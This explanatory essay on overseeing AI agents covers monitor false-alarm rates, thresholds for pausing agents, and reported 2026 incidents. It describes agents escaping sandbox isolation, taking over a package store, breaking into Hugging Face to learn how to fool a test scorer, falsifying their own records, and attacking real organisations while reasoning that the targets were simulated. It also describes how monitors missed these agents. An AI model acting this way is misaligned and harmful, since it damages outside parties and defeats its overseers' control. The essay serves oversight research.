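Several alerts can also share a cause in the agents' instructions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent that was refused access and tried several ways around the refusal before it complied. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its developer prompt had encouraged this. After it changed the wording, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. Ten such alerts before the change would have been closer to one piece of evidence about the prompt than to ten pieces of evidence about the agents.

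### Errors add up over a session

The ten-million example assumes that the monitor gives one verdict per session. Many monitors judge every action, and then a small error rate grows quickly. If each of *n* actions has a chance *p* of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% error rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one error over ten steps and 64% over twenty. If errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of actions would flag 9.5% of harmless sessions with 100 actions each. Over ten million such sessions, it would wrongly flag about 950,000, compared with 10,000 if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of sessions. If false alarms cluster in the same sessions, the overseer has fewer sessions to review.

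Keeping a monitor at a chosen error rate is also hard. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activity for signs that it would obey planted instructions. Two had thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases, but on new cases the rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Another had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Some monitors can't reach a low false alarm rate at all. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to one harmless session in 200, no threshold can bring its false alarms below 0.5% without stopping all its alarms.

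Checking a false alarm rate takes many harmless sessions. Gao gives a formula for the smallest number of sessions that can support a threshold at a chosen confidence level. A 5% rate at 95% confidence requires 59 independent sessions. By the same formula, a 0.1% rate requires about 3,000, and Axelsson's rate of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000. A company with millions of sessions can do this if the test sessions resemble the ones it will monitor later.

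The 99% catch rate is harder to check because overseers have few confirmed cases of agents preparing harm. They can instruct agents to misbehave and count how many the monitor catches, but an agent that misbehaves for its own reasons might act differently.

### When is stopping the agent worth it?

An alarm that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 may still justify stopping the agent. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is preparing harm, *C* the cost of stopping a harmless agent, and *L* the loss if the overseer lets a harmful one continue. Stopping the agent wastes *C* only if it was harmless, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Letting it continue costs *p* × *L* on average. Stopping is cheaper when

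*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If the loss is 1,000 times *C*, the cost of a needless stop, the threshold is one in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The alarm in the example is right about one time in 1,010, so the overseer roughly breaks even. Stopping every flagged agent would waste about 10,000 × *C* and prevent losses of about 9,900 × *C*. If the loss is 10,000 times *C*, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, and the alarm's chance of being right is about ten times that. The overseer should stop every flagged agent, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

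Pausing an agent does less harm than shutting it down, so the threshold for pausing is even lower. Suppose that shutting down a harmless agent does 100 units of harm, pausing one does 1, and missing an attack does 100,000. The threshold is then about 0.1% for shutting down and about 0.001% for pausing. Shutting down all 10,000 harmless flagged agents would do a million units of harm, while pausing them would do 10,000. If the overseer then shuts down only the agents that have left a login key, the 100 harmless ones among them add 10,000 units, for a total of 20,000.

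OpenAI's monitoring includes a pause of this kind. Fortune (2026) reports that new tools alert the company's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the activity automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. IT Brief UK reports that when the monitor pauses a session of the long-running model, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. A false alarm then does little harm, as long as the user is available and reviews the case properly.

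The formula also assumes that stopping the agent prevents the whole loss. In the failing build, the agent has already read the password file, and stopping it doesn't undo that. If stopping prevents only half the loss, the threshold roughly doubles. Some pauses are also disruptive, for instance when the agent is halfway through moving a live database.

Nobody knows the base rate or the loss precisely. If one session in ten million were harmful, rather than ten in ten million, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be right. In the last example, that would no longer justify a shutdown, but it would still justify a pause. This is a good reason to prefer responses that still make sense if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

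### What the companies' searches found

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is the closest real-life case to the ten-million example. Tarre reports that by March 2026 it had covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

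That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read. The alert rate is at most one in 10,000 sessions, much lower than the invented monitor's. A low rate could mean that the monitor is precise, that it misses a lot, or both.

Finding no cases at the highest level limits how common such behaviour can be, but the limit depends on the share of cases the monitor catches. Suppose it finds none in 20 million sessions. If it catches every case, the true rate is below about three in 20 million, with 95% confidence. If it catches one case in ten, the limit is about 30 in 20 million. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor did flag every incident that employees reported separately, which is reassuring about behaviour that employees can see, but an agent quietly preparing harm would be less likely to appear in their reports.

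Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past security test runs for a different problem, Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems, and found three incidents involving six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

The review had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and identified a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing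 else as serious.

The two searches give very different base rates for nearly the same events. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because that search included a huge number of sessions in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. An overseer should use the base rate for the kind of job that raised the alarm. For a security test with a possible route to the internet, one in 23,500 is a much closer estimate, and at that rate an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 990 would be right about 4% of the time.

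The wider search is better evidence than the first, but it could easily have missed cases. It found all four known incidents, but a search that misses one incident in five would still do that about 41% of the time. The filter also looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that collected passwords inside a company's network and never went online. Claude did the second stage of the review, and in a separate check, Anthropic found that one of its Claude-based monitors would probably have missed the worst of the incidents because the agent's written reasoning misled the monitor.

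Anthropic did not find any of these incidents through an alarm either. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also says that staff reviewing flagged training environments had dismissed some real problems as false alarms.

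According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read only a 0.2% sample of some internal traffic. If the invented monitor read 0.2% of the ten million sessions, it would raise about 20 false alarms and have a 2% chance of catching any of the ten harmful agents. An alarm would still have about a one in a thousand chance of being right, but the overseer could learn almost nothing from a month without a true alarm.

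Anthropic's report, as ai.rud.is recounts, also describes a case that the company's monitoring missed completely. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helper agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

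## What did overseers see before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

On 21 July 2026, two days before Anthropic began its search, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen odd behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the tests continued or resumed within days. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists several warning signs that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Wohlstetter's point about signals and noise applies here too, so it is fairer to take the signs in order and ask what staff could have learned from each at the time.

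### The tests and the package store

Most of these events involve ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to find out how much the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended to keep them isolated from one another.

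The agents had no internet connection of their own but still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. Many agents shared one login to it, so separate agents could leave things there for each other.

### A note asking for a missing file

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Within a day, other agents had found notes like this and were leaving their own. According to OpenAI, they could do this with the login it had given them, without breaking into anything.

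On its own, the note is close to harmless, because the agent openly requested something its task required. An overseer could have explained the note by looking at the task, which depended on a file the agent had no permitted way to get. Four days earlier, another agent had received a spreadsheet task full of web links it couldn't open, and had tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the material from the internet. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, so an overseer who read both sessions would have had good reason to fix the tasks and little reason to suspect an attack. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone read the sessions at the time.

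By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes. Any later agent that read the notes could now use a working route that an earlier agent had found. An overseer who opened the later agent's session would have seen it use the route immediately, without the exploration that led to it, and only the notes connected the two sessions.

### What a team saw in late May

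Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the collection of notes that came to be called the message board, and cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI hasn't said what the team concluded. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that people did not yet understand what the board and the access meant for containment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, interprets the same facts more harshly, as showing that a team watched agents communicate and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's account shows that the work continued and that the leaders who handled the July compromise hadn't understood what the board was, but not that anyone considered a halt and rejected it. Mowshowitz also complains that the technical report contains no reasoning by OpenAI's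 employees, which would settle the question.

If the team had read the board, requests for missing files would have suggested that agents were stuck on broken tasks. Directions for reaching the internet would have meant that the problem had spread beyond one agent or one run. The team could also have checked whether the forbidden access came from one badly configured experiment or several.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives months before the attack because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen the messages. The employees' complaint was general, so although it helps to explain why nobody followed up the notes,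 it doesn't show that anyone foresaw what the agents would do.

### Was it reasonable to let the run continue on 27 June?

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts of their own, and nobody noticed. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a check of machines on a network to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

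OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons, but good ones are easy to imagine. Agents in ExploitGym are told to break into software, and agents doing that will scan things. A sweep, which MITRE classifies as Discovery, is weak evidence of anything worse. The activity was inside the research network, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that the responders knew of the new administrator accounts or of the forbidden internet access in May. People who run security tests presumably see many alerts caused by the tests themselves. Once the responders had traced the alert to a hacking test, they had a true but incomplete explanation.

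The explanation accounted for the sweep much better than for the rest of what overseers found. An ExploitGym agent has permission to attack one assigned program through one specified weakness. It doesn't need the internal network for that, and it certainly doesn't need to talk to agents working on other tasks. By the task-value test, the agents were clearly out of scope, several of them together, and overseers could have concluded this on the day.

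Overseers still couldn't tell from this whether the agents were stuck and looking for help or collecting access for later. A list of Artifactory's accounts would have been good evidence, because two new administrators had appeared the night before and no ExploitGym task requires an administrator account on the package store. The notes would also have helped, because agents had begun using them to share directions for getting online. Asking colleagues whether they had seen such a board before would have helped too, because one team had seen one a month earlier.

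Pausing a test also does far less harm than a real escape, so even a small chance of escape justified pausing. It is hard to see how the responders could have thought that chance negligible after finding that agents had got round their isolation. Letting the run continue was a defensible response to the port sweep alone, but given the board and the stepping stone, it would have been better to pause the run, check the accounts and tell someone senior.

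A pause might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from other runs that OpenAI launched ten days later. But it would probably have ended the agents' access to Artifactory about a week sooner. Probably more important, whoever handled the next alert would have known that the agents were cooperating.

### The outage of early July

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. When responders investigated on 5 July, they found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar package repositories, and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. The same day, they took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and told JFrog about the weakness. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

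This would have been a good response to an outside intruder, because it removed the foothold and closed the hole, leaving the intruder to start again with less. But OpenAI was about to launch new agents from the same models, with the same kinds of tasks and the same reasons to look for a way around them. OpenAI notes that some of these agents came from a research model it had trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed. Wiping the board during the rebuild did not change anything that model had learned.

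The evidence on 5 July was much stronger than it had been on 27 June. Lasting access is one of the best signs of preparation, and the responders had found a persistent account and tools for running commands. They still needed to know whether the agents had done this once to get past an obstacle or now did such things habitually. The sightings in May and June suggested a habit. However, the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the board or what it meant, although on-call staff had linked the port sweep to the board eight days earlier. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention anyone reading the old notes before the tests resumed, though responders had preserved the storage.

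The restart on 7 July is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. By 7 July, the staff had proof of a serious compromise, and OpenAI was deciding whether to begin new runs, so waiting would only have delayed them.

### The break-in, which OpenAI didn't see

The first agents in the main set of runs that outside investigators later examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet roughly three hours later. The table uses times from OpenAI's report and counts back from when agents first got secrets out of a Hugging Face server.

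| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Hours before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the public internet | 77 |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Started a new message board in Artifactory | 61 |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran their own code in an application that a customer was hosting on Modal, a cloud computing company | 44 |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Posted 14 working Hugging Face logins, which they had found exposed online, to the board | 19 |
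| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained credentials from a Hugging Face server | 0 |

About eleven and a half hours after the breach, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI has not reported any alert or investigation of its own during this period.

The best evidence of how the agents behaved comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside inquiry by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest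 were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents changed course quickly. Only about a fifth of those on the board were working on Hugging Face before one of them showed that it could get data out, and by that afternoon more than 90% had joined in. An overseer who examined one of these agents on the evening of 10 July might have found only that it was trying to cheat on a test. That finding would have been correct but a poor guide to what the agent did the next day. The agent's aim probably hadn't changed overnight, but a new way of pursuing it had appeared on the board.

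Activity then dropped sharply at around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, but couldn't identify it. Some agents did lose interest because the attack was turning up little they could use, but most of the drop had nothing to do with the agents' intentions. Anyone watching only the level of activity could easily have mistaken the whole drop for a loss of interest. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

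### How OpenAI made the connection

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached any of its data. At that point nobody seems to have considered that the intruder might have come from OpenAI, although two weeks earlier OpenAI had found agents in control of its own package store.

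The alert that finally led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI itself. A security tool had detected unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, as they had in June, but this time they stopped the runs, starting at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. A slower response might have left OpenAI with fewer ways to see what was happening.

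At that point nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

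These matches distinguished between possible explanations far better than the earlier signs did. A port sweep could come from a hacking test, a stuck agent or an agent preparing an attack. But a single intruder was almost the only plausible explanation for two separate investigations finding the same stolen credentials and the same storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. The matches existed only because the break-in had already happened, so investigators could use them to identify the intruder but not to warn anyone beforehand.

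### What the agents were after

The outside inquiry found that, within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Many of them already had an answer, but they had read ExploitGym's published paper and believed that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, would also check how they had got the flag. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show how the check worked, so that they could fool it. People at first described the attack a little differently, as a theft of answers to the test the agents were taking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column from the week after the disclosure, gives that account.

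The agents attacked another company to learn about this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have it. They could have passed by handing in the flag.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
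| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure in general | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for around 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main reason for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and many agents probably wanted the records because of what they might reveal about the scorer. The sample also consists of agents that followed others in, since the ones that found the way in had done so earlier. Still, 97 out of 100 is a large majority, and the agents' behaviour after 9 July supports it. They had the answers that day, so most of them should have stopped then if they had only wanted answers, but they carried on for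 days.

OpenAI's analysis found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. We would expect this if agents turned to the board because they were stuck. An agent with a hostile purpose of its own would have had little reason to wait for a hard task.

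The figure may also reflect how long the agents ran. Agents with hard tasks ran for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find the board, so some may have joined because they had more time to come across it. Under either explanation, most of the agents that joined had hard tasks.

Training probably made matters worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on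 data, rose sharply.

All this fits an agent pursuing its task by forbidden means much better than one with a separate plan to do damage. The agents knew they were exceeding their authorisation. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack on the target server and not on Hugging Face. Some limited what they did on ethical grounds. One agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. Hardly any refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

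The category of forbidden means doesn't cover every case. The 66 agents that wanted credentials or infrastructure in general were gathering means without a definite use for them, as an agent preparing an attack would. Another case resembled hijacking, but no outsider was involved. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, until another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. An overseer who looked only for text planted by an outsider would have missed that influence.

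### What the outside inquiry could and couldn't establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed with them on seven questions, all about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. They admit they worried that a tough report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

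The investigators have good evidence about the board. OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of transcripts for their last visit, and they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. Their earlier, smaller selection covered roughly 30% of the activity, and with it they had missed several important findings, including that agents had falsified entries in their own records. At least 96 transcripts contain such entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases.

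The analysis is weaker. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The inquiry's scope is the biggest limit on using it to judge the overseers. It didn't cover the events of May or 19 July, or assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it wasn't part of their job. The account of what staff saw on 27 June and 5 July, and how they interpreted it, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

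### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, because agents were on the internet 77 hours before they got anything out of Hugging Face and had a new message board 61 hours before. They also wrote openly about what they were doing, so their reasoning would have given a monitor plenty of evidence.

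A page "more than a day" before the breach could have been early enough for Hugging Face but too late for Modal's customer. The agents got into the application on Modal 44 hours before the breach, so a page 30 hours ahead, for example, would have come 14 hours after that intrusion. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when the page would have gone out or what activity would have triggered it.

The greater difficulty is hindsight. Before reviewing past runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". It doesn't specify whether the monitor now in use has the same improvements. If it does, the claim is only that a monitor adjusted to recognise this incident would recognise it. That is worth knowing, since a monitor that failed even there would be useless, but it is little evidence of how the monitor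 would do on the next incident.

OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and a monitor can catch any past incident if it pages people often enough. Milder cheating is common in this sort of work and could trigger false alarms. The July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would page someone 20 times in a single experiment.

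This weakness is plainer in another of OpenAI's counterfactual claims, that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. No doubt they would have, since ExploitGym consists of hacking. But safeguards that flag both the authorised task and the unauthorised attack can't help an overseer tell them apart.

A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings and then run it on sessions that weren't used to improve it. These should include ordinary security tests and incidents of a different kind, such as the ones at Anthropic. OpenAI could then publish how many incidents the monitor caught and how many times it would have paged someone unnecessarily.

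Even a perfect monitor could only have prompted a person to investigate. A security tool did prompt an investigation on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the people who investigated found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts would probably have helped that day, unless the responders had taken the link to a hacking test as proof that nothing was wrong.

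## Can an agent's own reasoning show what it intends?

When OpenAI's responders traced the June port sweep to a hacking test, they could in principle have read in the transcripts what each agent wrote before it acted. The agencies investigating Volt Typhoon had no comparable record.

Besides reading an AI agent's written reasoning and complete logs, overseers can resample, which means rerunning the model from a point in a recorded session, often with a detail changed, to see what it does. A company that owns the model can also use interpretability tools, which are meant to show what the model represents internally as it writes. Anthropic used all of these methods to investigate incidents in which its own models attacked real organisations. Its first diagnosis relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, and it withdrew that diagnosis six weeks later.

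### Anthropic's four incidents

All four incidents happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

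| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. It ran on 15 outside systems, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | They were part of a simulation |
| An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5 | Lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, searched the network nearby and broke into an outside system | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
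| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In one run it downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to give up, then broke into an outside machine | They were part of the exercise |

On 30 July, when it knew of three of these incidents, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It argued that Claude had believed the real systems were simulated, and that the prompts had given it some reason to believe this. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

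Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) retracts the argument about belief. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on its task even when that could cause harm.

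In terms of the failing-build example, Anthropic now attributed the incidents less to confusion about scope and more to pursuing the task by forbidden means. It still found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. The new diagnosis is based on three of the incidents, because Anthropic has only briefly examined the one involving Opus 4.6.

### Did Mythos 5 believe what it wrote?

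Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed that the repository's registration page had bot protection and wrote that this looked like the real internet. In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real repository would be a genuine attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. It never seriously reopened the question, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

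Anthropic tested this reading by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and didn't address whether they were real in the remaining 27%.

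The comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, and they saw each result without the earlier context, which included the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Even an honest reader who had seen that statement would call more of the results simulated than the copies did.

However, the prompt stayed the same throughout the run, so it doesn't explain why the model's answers changed. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

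The research model spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) investigating whether the internet was real, and ran tests. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. The model still leaned towards the convenient answer that the internet wasn't real, classing 31% of the evidence as real when a separate copy classed 66% as real. Mythos 5, by contrast, never tested its belief systematically, even when its plan had it looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is unlikely to be part of any exercise. This difference is useful to an overseer, because an agent that cares whether its target is real has a reason to check.

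### Questioning the agent

Anthropic's pauses let an overseer interview the agent. The overseer can stop a recorded session at any point, insert a question and read the answer, any number of times. The answers depend heavily on how the overseer asks.

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether the company it was attacking was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. It said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. So Opus 4.7 could work out that it had no permission, but in reruns of key moments, its reasoning raised ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

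Mythos 5's answers were more evasive. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model retracted the admission and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of them.

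The research model was more candid but hardly more careful. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

These answers are poor evidence of what the models believed during the incidents, but better evidence of what they could have recognised if they had asked themselves. This helps distinguish confusion from carelessness.

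### Changing the evidence and running it again

Resampling can test whether an agent's stated reason is why it acts. If an agent attacks a server because it thinks the server is simulated, strong evidence that the server is real should change what it does. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts and comparing the results.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
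| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its sandbox about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was an established business | Engaged the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
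| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the site that access was not permitted | Engaged it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | Never engaged it |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's details with fake ones | Never stopped, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Always stopped |

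Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but part of the exercise. Making the company look more real didn't change the model's behavior, but removing the apparent permission did, so the reason it gave was probably close to its actual one.

The result for Mythos 5 was very different. With the added signs, it wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, yet it acted outside its sandbox just as often. So at most of the points Anthropic tested, the belief that it was in a simulation was not why the model continued. The outright statement did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to attack a system as long as it could find a reason to think the system wasn't real, and mostly unwilling once it couldn't.

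Resampling also undermined the reassurance Anthropic had taken in July from the research model backing off after it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run may have been lucky. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If the stretches are not independent, a model that carries on once may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

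The effect of a scope reminder weakened within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when there was one step in between, and 40% when there were three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also saw it in the research model and Opus 4.7. An agent respecting its limits right after reading them is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave several steps later.

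Perhaps the best evidence against a hostile purpose came when Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up during the incident, but the command it used was broken. An agent that wanted access to other people's systems for its own purposes would have had much less reason to give up.

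Longer reruns only approximate the original environment, because another Claude model generated the results that came back. The reruns also start partway through a session, so the agent may just continue what it was already doing. AI graders sorted most of the outputs, and staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

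### Outside checks on the diagnosis

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident with the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

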